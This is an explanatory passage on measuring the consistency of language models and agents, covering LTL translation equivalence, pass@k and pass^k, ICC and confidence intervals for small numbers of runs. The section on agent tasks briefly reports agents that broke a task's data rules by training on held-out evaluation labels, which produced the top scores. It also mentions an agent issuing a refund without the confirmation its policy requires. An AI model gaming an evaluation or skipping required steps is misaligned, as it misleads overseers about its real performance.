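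When two formulas are not equivalent, a trace that satisfies one but not the other shows how they differ. For example, a trace in which a is true only at the first step and b only at the third satisfies "always (a implies eventually b)" but not "always (a implies b)". *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (2026) describes an online version of the tool that returns such traces.

The check can be slow for long formulas. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, note that deciding whether any trace satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. The worst-case running time of every known method for such problems grows exponentially with input length. This growth is unlikely to matter for formulas that each express one requirement. Comparing every pair within the 90 groups of five formulas in Newcomb and Ochoa's study would take only 900 checks.

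In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (2026) ask a model for several LTL translations of a requirement, group logically equivalent formulas into classes and rank the classes by size. Logical equivalence is transitive, so the order of comparison doesn't affect the classes, as it can when grouping free text.

An equivalence check compares formulas only with one another, so it can't show whether they match the requirement. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override except under two special conditions. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula that permits the override when neither condition holds but doesn't forbid it when one does. Four of the six models got this requirement wrong in all five runs.

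### Why the symbols must match first

A letter in a formula has no meaning until someone links it to a condition in the real system. Danso and colleagues therefore regard an equivalence check as meaningless if the formulas use different propositions. Suppose five runs translate the requirement "The pump must be off whenever the alarm sounds":

| Run | Formula | Meaning of the letters |
|---|---|---|
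| 1 | Always (a implies b) | a: the alarm sounds; b: the pump is off |
| 2 | Always (not a, or b) | a: the alarm sounds; b: the pump is off |
| 3 | Always (a implies b) | a: the pump is off; b: the alarm sounds |
| 4 | Always not (a and b) | a: the alarm sounds; b: the pump is running |
| 5 | Always a | a: the pump is off whenever the alarm sounds |

Runs 1, 2, 4 and 5 express the requirement. Run 3 reverses it, because it says that the alarm must sound whenever the pump is off. The score depends on how the researcher compares the formulas:

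| Comparison | Answer classes | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, ignoring the names of propositions | {1, 3}, {2}, {4}, {5} | 0.1 |
| Logical equivalence of the formulas as written | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5} | 0.3 |
| Logical equivalence after matching the letters to real conditions | {1, 2, 4, 5}, {3} | 0.6 |

The structural rule treats runs 1 and 2 as different although they are equivalent, and matches runs 1 and 3 although they are not. Newcomb and Ochoa may have noticed cases like run 3 when they compared formulas by hand, but their stated rule doesn't exclude them. A structural score can therefore be higher or lower than the true agreement in meaning.

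Renaming the letters is enough to compare runs 1 and 3 correctly, but not runs 4 and 5. Run 4 uses the opposite proposition, so the software also needs the rule that the pump is running exactly when it is not off. Run 5 puts the whole requirement into one proposition, which someone has to break up before the software can compare it with the others. Newcomb and Ochoa found that their models often did both, creating a new proposition for an opposite instead of using "not" and combining several conditions in one proposition.

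The simplest solution is to give the model a fixed list of propositions. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this for a dialysis machine, using a different kind of logic. Their list had 85 variables, and their equivalence check included background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative. Without those facts, a check could classify two formulas as not equivalent even if they differ only in situations that can't occur.

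Newcomb and Ochoa suggest supplying the propositions in advance because it might improve accuracy. It would also change what the consistency score measures, because the model would no longer have to decide which conditions to represent. The score therefore needs to be measured the way the model will be used, with a list if one will always be supplied and without one if the model will choose the propositions itself. Without a list, the evaluator will have to match the symbols afterwards.

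Models sometimes use propositions that aren't on the list. Danso and colleagues exclude formulas that do this from their accuracy figures and report them separately. Excluding them from a consistency score would make a model look more consistent than it is. Bayat and Jungers discard invalid formulas but still count them in the total number of runs. If six of ten runs give equivalent formulas and two give invalid ones, the largest class has a share of 0.6 rather than 0.75.

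### The lowest agreement in meaning that fits the results

Newcomb and Ochoa don't report how often formulas agreed in meaning, but their correctness results imply a minimum if all correct formulas for a requirement are equivalent. The following calculation of that minimum is not part of their study.

GPT 5.2 wrote 62 correct formulas out of 75. If c of the five formulas for a requirement are correct, they form c(c − 1)/2 matching pairs out of ten. The fifth correct formula on a requirement adds four matching pairs, while the fourth adds only three. The total is therefore smallest when the correct formulas are spread as evenly as possible, with four on 13 requirements and five on the other two:

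Minimum pairwise agreement = (13 × 0.6 + 2 × 1) / 15 ≈ 0.65

This is well above the structural score of 0.37. The incorrect formulas can't lower the minimum, because the calculation already treats them as matching nothing. Some may match a correct formula, since Newcomb and Ochoa marked formulas down for certain faults of presentation, such as wording a proposition in the negative.

The counts worked out earlier give a higher minimum because the correct formulas were not spread evenly. Eleven requirements had five correct formulas each, and the other four had four, two, one and none, so the minimum is (11 × 1 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 15 = 0.78.

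For Gemini 3 Pro, the three published correctness figures give a minimum of 0.69 for consistency in meaning, close to its structural score of 0.67. Both models could be more consistent than their minimums, so the calculation doesn't show which model's answers agree in meaning more often. Given these minimums, though, GPT 5.2's last place for structure is not evidence that it would come last for meaning.

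### When correct formulas are not equivalent

The assumption behind these minimums can fail when a requirement is ambiguous. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant". The grant could come at the same step as the request, at the next step or at any later step. These readings lead to three different formulas, and any of them could be correct depending on what the engineer meant:

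- Always (request implies grant)
- Always (request implies next grant)
- Always (request implies next eventually grant)

If a model writes each of the first two formulas twice and the third once, a lenient grader could mark all five answers correct, but pairwise agreement in meaning would be only 0.2.

Newcomb and Ochoa describe two of their requirements as ambiguous and list "next" or "eventually" as possible operators for a third, so at least three requirements may have this problem. Even if GPT 5.2's formulas for all three had no matching pairs, the minimum of 0.78 would fall only to 0.58. The minimum could fall further if other requirements also allow several readings.

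Hall and Eiers use this kind of disagreement to find ambiguous requirements. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 requirements for the dialysis machine five times at temperature 1. For 12 requirements, the five translations were not all equivalent. For example, one requirement set a limit for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another set a different limit for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on which range includes exactly 200.

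The model then rewrote the 12 requirements until the translations of each one were all equivalent. This shows that the new wording was clear to the model, but not that it kept the intended meaning. In one original requirement, a pump delivers a drug "at the set rate or set volume", but the rewritten version leaves out the volume. An engineer therefore has to check the rewritten text.

Disagreement between runs also doesn't prove that a requirement is ambiguous, because a model can misread a clear sentence in some runs. To tell ambiguity from misreading, someone has to read the formulas and decide whether each is a reasonable interpretation of the requirement.

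Formulas that are not equivalent may still work for the same purpose. A system that always grants a request at the next step also satisfies a formula that allows the grant at any later step. Bayat and Jungers use this to design controllers, the software that steers a machine. They combine the most common classes of formulas into one stricter formula that requires all of them, so the controller satisfies every reading included. When no controller can do this, their method returns nothing.

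This one-way relationship helps decide whether a formula is safe to use, but it can't be an equivalence rule because it isn't symmetric. The next-step formula implies the later-step formula, but a system that grants requests after ten steps satisfies only the later-step one.

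## Agent tasks judged by their outcome

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It takes an action, such as searching a database or editing a file, reads the result and then chooses its next action. Two runs of the same task can reach the same outcome through very different steps, so researchers usually compare only the outcomes and count two runs as the same if both succeed or both fail.

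*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service tasks. The agent works for an online shop or an airline, follows a written policy, and can look up and change records in a database. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions that the agent can't see. A run succeeds if the final database is identical to the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount of a refund. The designers worded each customer's instructions so that only one final database could be correct.

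The model that plays the customer gets the same instructions in every run but words its messages differently each time. The results therefore reflect both the agent's own variation and its sensitivity to the customer's wording.

### pass@k and pass^k

Yao and colleagues took one measure of repeated success, pass@k, from research on code generation and introduced another, pass^k:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. It suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as programs that come with reliable tests.
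- **pass^k** is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It suits tasks such as customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and needs it to work.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. In practice p is unknown, so researchers run the task n times, count the successes c, and use these unbiased estimates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

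pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

As before, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one success.

Suppose four of five runs succeed and k is 3. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them leave out the failed run, so pass^3 is 0.40. Every group of three contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 1.

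*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains why raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a plug-in estimate of pass^k that is too high on average. For k = 3, the estimate here is 0.8³, or about 0.51. This calculation amounts to drawing three runs with replacement, so a single successful run can count three times. The table shows the results over many sets of five runs if the true success rate is 0.8 and the true pass^3 is therefore 0.512.

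| Successes in five runs | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.328 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.058 | 0 | 0.06 or less |
| **Average** | | **0.512** | **0.585** |

The unbiased estimate is right on average but very imprecise for a single task. Its standard error here is 0.36, so it is mainly useful when averaged over many tasks.

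Researchers have to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall success rate to the power k gives a different number. GPT-4o, an older model, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in τ-bench on average. If it had a 61% chance of solving each task, pass^8 would be about 2%. The actual figure was about 25%, because GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

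pass^k measures repeated success, which is narrower than consistency. An agent that always fails has a pass^k of zero, although its outcomes never change. All k runs agree if they all succeed or all fail, so:

Total agreement rate = pass^k + (1 − pass@k)

### What a success-or-failure rule treats as the same

In τ-bench, a run succeeds only if it ends with the one correct final database. An agent that refunded a different wrong amount in each of five runs would fail all five and so count as perfectly consistent. The same would happen to a model that named five different wrong cities if its answers were marked only correct or incorrect.

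Failures also differ in their consequences. A customer who never received a refund can ask again, but a refund to the wrong customer creates a second problem. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) sorted failed runs on Thinkingbox, their benchmark of business tasks, by the main visible problem. In 28% of o3-pro's failures and 2% of Claude Opus 5's, that problem was a completed change that left the records in the wrong state.

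Successful runs can also differ in ways that matter. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but still leaves the database in the correct state.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They combined three agent programs with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. All 312 runs produced a predictor that the researchers could score, so checking only for that would have shown perfect consistency. The researchers used a finer measure, each predictor's AUROC on a million flights that the agents never saw.

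Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. With only three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably telling two pairings apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the gap between their averages.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labelled flights reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a comparison based only on the outcome would have ranked those seven as the best. A test of agents therefore needs a separate check for broken rules, even when its measure of success is precise.

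### Consistency of outcomes, actions and costs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined the steps agents took as well as the outcome. The Princeton team tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available.

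For τ-bench, the team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Such errors can distort measured consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent that acts correctly in every run will fail every time if the answer key is wrong.

The study measures three kinds of consistency, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Outcome consistency** is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.
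- **Trajectory consistency** compares the agent's actions in each pair of runs. One part compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares the order of the actions.
- **Resource consistency** compares quantities such as time and cost. The researchers divide the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean, average the results, and take e to the power of minus that average. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is 0.61.

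Outcome consistency was low for every model on both benchmarks. Costs varied noticeably between runs, especially on GAIA, where website content affects how many steps an agent needs.

Agents repeated the types of action much more consistently than their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and see it as a sign of limited planning. But part of this result follows from the definitions. Suppose one run looks up the customer, looks up the purchase, checks the policy and issues a refund, while another checks the policy first and then does the rest in the same order. Both take the same four actions, so the score for types is 1 even though the order differs.

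The score for order uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Moving the policy check takes two edits here. Dividing two by the sequence length of four and subtracting the result from one gives a score of 0.5.

For any two runs, the score for types is at least as high as the score for order, so only the size of the gap is informative. This is because edits must correct differences in how often each action occurs as well as where it occurs, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence used for types is never larger than the edit distance used for order. Even a large gap may be harmless, because an agent can often look up two records in either order. The order matters when one action must come first, such as asking for confirmation before issuing a refund.

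### The outcome score and its bias

The outcome score is closely related to pairwise agreement. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs have the same outcome with probability A = p² + (1 − p)². Therefore:

2A − 1 = 4p² − 4p + 1 = (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is thus twice the pairwise agreement minus one. A task with a success rate of 0.5 has a pairwise agreement of 0.5 and an outcome consistency of 0. A true outcome consistency of 0.64 means that two runs agree 82% of the time.

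The study's version is a plug-in estimate, because it uses the observed rate p̂ in place of p. With K runs, p̂ has a variance of p(1 − p)/K, and this raises the average score:

Average plug-in score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For a coin-flip task with five runs, the excess is 4 × 0.25 / 5 = 0.2. The table shows where it comes from.

| Split of the five runs | Probability | Plug-in score | 2 × pairwise agreement − 1 |
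|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.3125 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.625 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| **Average** | | **0.2** | **0** |

The right-hand column uses the unbiased estimate of pairwise agreement. It can be negative for a single task, but it averages to the true value. Readers can also correct a published average C with the formula (KC − 1)/(K − 1). For five runs, a published score of 0.60 becomes 0.50. The correction is larger for less consistent agents, so the plug-in score understates the differences in consistency between agents.

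The published study fixed a different error in this formula. An earlier preprint, which covered 14 models, divided the variance of each task's outcomes by p(1 − p). But the variance of a success-or-failure outcome is p(1 − p), so the ratio is 1 whenever the runs disagree at all. Subtracting that ratio from 1 would give a score of 0 to both a four-to-one split and a three-to-two split.

The published version divides the variance by 0.25, the largest value it can have for a binary outcome, so the measure is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, which equals (2p − 1)². The acknowledgements mention a mistake in the preprint without describing it, and the mistake was probably the old calculation. One passage in the appendix still describes that calculation.

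The new formula cannot completely separate consistency from accuracy, which the preprint's formula was meant to do. An agent with an average success rate of 90% must have a true outcome consistency of at least 0.64, the value when it has a 90% chance of success on every task. At an average of 50%, any score from 0 to 1 is possible. Consistent failure also raises the score. Some models in the study were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they got them wrong every time.

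### How much a benchmark score changes between runs

Most papers on agents run each task once and report the share of successes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested how reliable this is on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems for an agent to fix. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass it the results. They ran each pair on the full set ten times at each of two temperatures, making 60,000 attempts in total.

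In each of the 12 configurations, the highest of the ten scores exceeded the lowest by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with one scaffold. If two agents are run once each and one scores two or three points higher, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

As in the multiple-choice experiments, setting the temperature to 0 did not make the runs identical. It did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six agents and only delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0.

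In one example at temperature zero, two runs had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory fixed the problem. An early difference like this can lead to opposite outcomes, although the runs could also have diverged later for other reasons.

As with multiple-choice questions, the average score can be fairly stable even when many individual tasks change outcome between runs. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 percentage points. If outcomes on different tasks are independent within a run, the variance of the score is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of tasks, where p is the probability of solving a given task. With 500 tasks, the average of p(1 − p) is 500 × 0.015², or 0.1125. Two runs have different outcomes on a task with probability 2p(1 − p), so they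 would disagree on about 22% of the tasks.

The repeated-success scores also show how often outcomes changed:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Five runs with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

The last column is pass@5 minus pass^5, the expected share of tasks on which five runs would include both successes and failures.

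Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs of each agent a researcher needs to detect a true difference. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the formula is:

Runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about 9 runs per agent to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The number of runs depends just as strongly on the standard deviation. Detecting a one-point difference takes 8 runs per agent at the lowest standard deviation in the study (0.7) and 51 at the highest (1.8).

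### Separating task differences from run differences

An agent can have an average success rate of 50% because it always solves half of the tasks, or because it has an even chance on every task. Intraclass correlation (ICC) distinguishes between these cases. It divides the total variance of the outcomes into variance between tasks, which comes from differences in difficulty, and variance within tasks, which comes from differences between runs:

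ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The ICC is 1 for the agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and 0 for the agent with an even chance of solving each task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the ICC alongside accuracy, and gives the example of two agents with 73% accuracy but ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30.

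For success-or-failure outcomes, the total variance is m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. ICC therefore determines the average pairwise agreement:

Pairwise agreement = 1 − 2m(1 − m)(1 − ICC)

The two agents in the example have pairwise agreements of about 0.87 and 0.72. Rearranging the formula shows that ICC is agreement corrected for chance, like Fleiss's kappa, and like kappa it can be low even when nearly all outcomes are alike. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has a pairwise agreement of about 0.98 but an ICC of 0, because its chance of success doesn't vary between tasks.

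Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each GAIA question. On the hardest level, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent. But these figures imply a pairwise agreement of about 91% for GPT-4o and 82% for GPT-5, because GPT-4o nearly always failed. Pairwise agreement measures how often a second run would have the same outcome, while ICC measures how well one run separates the tasks an agent can solve from those it can't.

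They also argue that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if ICC rises too, but this is not always true. If an agent used to solve the same half of its tasks on every run and now has a 99% chance of solving each one, it has clearly improved, even though its ICC has fallen from 1 to 0.

The same split of the variance helps a researcher decide between more tasks and more runs. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is:

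Variance = (variance between tasks) / n + (variance within tasks) / (nT)

Adding runs reduces only the second term, so a fixed number of attempts gives the most precise estimate of average success on similar tasks when it is spread over as many tasks as possible, with few runs of each. Measuring consistency takes at least two runs per task, and Mustahsan and colleagues found that ICC stabilized only after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and 32 or more on complex reasoning.

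Treating repeated runs as extra tasks makes a result look too precise. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave 0.025. The confidence interval formula that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend has the same problem if the aim is to predict success on new tasks.

If the aim is only to compare agents on one fixed benchmark, differences between tasks add no uncertainty, and more runs can make the result as precise as needed. The calculation of 9 and 36 runs applies to this case. An agent that is better on those 500 software problems may not be better at fixing software in general.

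### Rankings by average and repeated success

Thinkingbox shows how much the choice of score can affect a ranking of recent models. It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the user. Software checks that the agent made the required changes to the records and no others, and for 30 tasks it also checks the final message. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task.

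With 20 runs per task, the estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks on which every run succeeded. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%. Kimi-K3's average was only about nine points lower, at 57.4%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time, so its outcomes varied on more than three-quarters of the tasks.

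The published standard errors make it possible to compare more models. The standard error of a model's average is the standard deviation of its success rates on individual tasks, divided by the square root of 507, so it reflects how much success rates differ between tasks. The rest of the total variance comes from differences between runs. For a given average, a larger standard error means a more consistent model, because its success rates are closer to 0 or 1.

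The table uses this relationship. The first two columns of numbers come from Li and colleagues, and the others are approximate calculations from them.

| Model | Average success (pass@1) | Standard error, in points | At least one of two runs succeeds (pass@2) | Both runs succeed (pass^2) | Pairwise agreement | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 1.91 | 71% | 62% | 92% | 0.82 |
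| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 1.63 | 75% | 56% | 81% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 1.66 | 72% | 52% | 80% | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 1.69 | 69% | 49% | 80% | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 2.03 | 62% | 55% | 93% | 0.85 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 1.55 | 70% | 44% | 74% | 0.47 |

GPT-6 Astra is fifth by average success but has the highest pairwise agreement of the six models. It ranks third when both of two runs must succeed, about one point behind GPT-5.4. It ranks last when one success is enough, because it usually fails again on a task it has already failed. Kimi-K3 has almost the same average success as GPT-6 Astra but benefits much more from a second attempt.

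Some of these differences are small compared with the standard errors, so the exact order is uncertain. The gap in pairwise agreement between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 is much larger, at about 19 points, although their average success differs by less than one point.

A company that can retry failed tasks might reasonably prefer a less consistent model. But every attempt in Thinkingbox starts from a fresh copy of the records. In real use, a second attempt would help only if someone noticed the failure and reversed any wrong changes first.

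## How much a handful of identical runs can show

People often claim that a model is consistent because it gave the same answer in five runs. That result is good evidence against a very unstable model, but a model that gives a different answer a fifth of the time could easily produce it. The calculations in this section assume that runs are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

### When the researcher names the answer first

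Suppose a researcher predicts that a model will say the meeting starts at 3:30 pm, runs the prompt n times and gets that answer every time. If the model gives the answer with probability p, the chance of this result is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If every run gives the predicted answer, the 95% lower bound on how often the model gives that answer is 0.55 for five runs, 0.74 for ten and 0.86 for twenty. A model that gave the predicted answer less than 55% of the time would give it in all five runs less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes the method. A researcher who always calculates the bound this way will set it too high at most 5% of the time.

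A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same result for larger samples. Let q be the total probability of all answers other than the predicted one. Its upper bound after n identical runs is the value that satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, so the bound is about 3/n. After 100 identical runs, for example, it is about 3%. The shortcut overestimates the bound for very small samples. For five runs it gives 0.6, while the exact bound is 0.45.

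Supporting a claim that the model gives the predicted answer at least 95% of the time takes 59 runs without an exception, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. A claim of 99% takes 299 runs.

Even a highly consistent model can easily fail these tests. A model that gives the predicted answer 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of doing so in 59 consecutive runs. A researcher can instead use a longer test that allows one exception, but has to choose it before seeing the results. With one exception allowed, it takes 93 runs to support a claim that the model gives the predicted answer at least 95% of the time.

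### When the runs name the answer

Researchers usually don't predict the answer in advance. They run the prompt, see five identical outputs and conclude that the model reliably gives that answer. This is weaker evidence than five matches to a predicted answer, because the outputs could have agreed on any answer.

Let m be the modal share, the probability of the model's most common answer. The chance that all n runs agree is Σ pₖⁿ. No pₖ is larger than m, so each term is at most mⁿ⁻¹ × pₖ. The probabilities pₖ add up to 1, which gives:

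Chance that all n runs agree ≤ mⁿ⁻¹

In effect, the first run provides the answer, and only the other n − 1 runs test whether it repeats. Setting mⁿ⁻¹ to 0.05 gives the simple bound in the table.

| Identical runs | Lower bound if the researcher named the answer | Simple bound if the runs named it | Exact bound if the runs named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
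| 10 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The last column uses the highest possible chance of agreement for each modal share, rather than the simpler limit mⁿ⁻¹. With ten or more runs, who named the answer makes almost no difference, because a less common answer is very unlikely to appear ten times in a row.

If a model gives two answers equally often, there is a 3% chance that five runs will all match the answer a researcher predicted, but a 6% chance that they will all match one another. Five identical runs therefore rule out an even split at the 95% level only if the researcher predicted the answer. Six identical runs rule it out without a prediction, because six runs would all agree only 3% of the time.

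Choosing which questions to report creates a larger problem. Suppose a model's answer to each of 20 questions is effectively a coin toss, and a researcher runs each question five times. There is a 72% chance that at least one question will produce five identical answers. Reporting only that question would mislead readers into thinking the model answers consistently.

### Unstable answers that look stable

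A model with a modal share of 0.8 gives the same answer in five runs out of five about a third of the time. Five more runs would then have a 67% chance of including at least one different answer.

How often identical runs mislead a researcher depends on the mix of stable and unstable questions. Suppose a model never changes its answer on half of the questions and gives its most common answer 80% of the time on each of the rest. About a quarter of the questions with five identical runs will then be unstable, compared with about a tenth of those with ten identical runs.

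A researcher who knows that a model hardly ever changes its answers on similar questions can reasonably draw a stronger conclusion from five identical runs than the bound of 0.48. But that conclusion relies partly on the other questions, so the researcher should report that evidence too.

### Why the usual error bars fail

A common way to put error bars on an observed share is the normal approximation:

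Share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n)

The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The formula fails most obviously at 0% and 100%. If all five runs agree, the share is 1, the expression under the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 1 to 1, as if five runs had proved the model perfectly consistent. At other shares close to 0 or 1, the interval includes impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1. With five runs, every possible result has one of these two faults.

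The table compares the normal approximation with three alternatives, all at the two-sided 95% level.

| Runs that gave the predicted answer | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.45 to 1.15 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.28 to 0.99 | 0.36 to 0.96 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.57 to 1 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.996 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 | 0.72 to 0.998 |
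| 20 of 20 | 1 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 | 0.84 to 0.999 |

- **The Wilson interval** contains every probability p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error comes from p itself instead of the observed share. It therefore doesn't collapse when all runs agree. In that case its lower end is n / (n + 3.84).
- **The exact interval** leaves out a value of p only if a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. For five of five, its lower end is 0.48 instead of 0.55 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% risk of error on each side.
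- **The Bayesian interval** starts from the assumption that all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After s matches in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations). They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate. Even with 100 observations, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation had a coverage of only 92.5%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also did badly. The team recommends the Wilson and Bayesian intervals, which came close to the intended coverage even in small samples. It found the exact interval wider than necessary.

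The normal approximation fails much more badly when a fairly consistent model is run only a few times. If a model gives the predicted answer 90% of the time, the approximation's 95% interval from five runs contains the true value only 40% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, all five runs give the predicted answer, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1.

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals perform well on average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, but they can do worse at a particular rate. With five runs and a true probability of 0.97, both have 86% coverage, because a single mismatch puts the upper end of the interval below 0.97. The exact interval has 99% coverage in this case, so it is safer for a claim about one question, especially a claim that the model gives an answer at least some minimum share of the time. For a typical benchmark score, the exact interval's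 extra width has little benefit.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

These intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and a researcher predicts one of them. Five planned runs would all match the prediction 3% of the time. If the researcher instead continues until five runs in a row match, up to 20 runs, the chance of getting five matches in a row is 25%.

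Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, developed a test that remains valid however often the researcher checks the results. The researcher names a target answer and sets the acceptable risk of error, which was 5% in the experiments. The test then tries to establish that the target is the model's single most common answer. It certifies the target as soon as two conditions hold:

1. **The target is clearly ahead of its closest observed rival.** The test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each run that gives the target multiplies the score by 1 + λ, and each run that gives the rival multiplies it by 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the target is no more common than the rival, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most one in 60. The right λ depends on unknown probabilities, so the test uses a weighted average of the scores for several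 values. This average must reach 60.
2. **No unseen answer could be more common.** The test calculates a lower bound on the target's probability and an upper bound on the probability of any single answer that has not appeared. The lower bound must be higher than the upper bound.

The score and the two bounds each have at most a one in 60 chance of being wrong, which adds up to the 5% risk. The researcher doesn't need a list of possible answers.

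If every run gives the target answer, the test takes nine runs to certify it as the most common one. A researcher who fixed the number of runs in advance would need only five. An answer that is not the single most common one has a probability of at most 0.5, so the chance that it appears in all five runs is at most 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The test takes four more runs because it lets the researcher check the result after every run.

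Certification doesn't mean that the model is consistent, because an answer with a probability of 0.2 can be the most common one if all the others are rarer.

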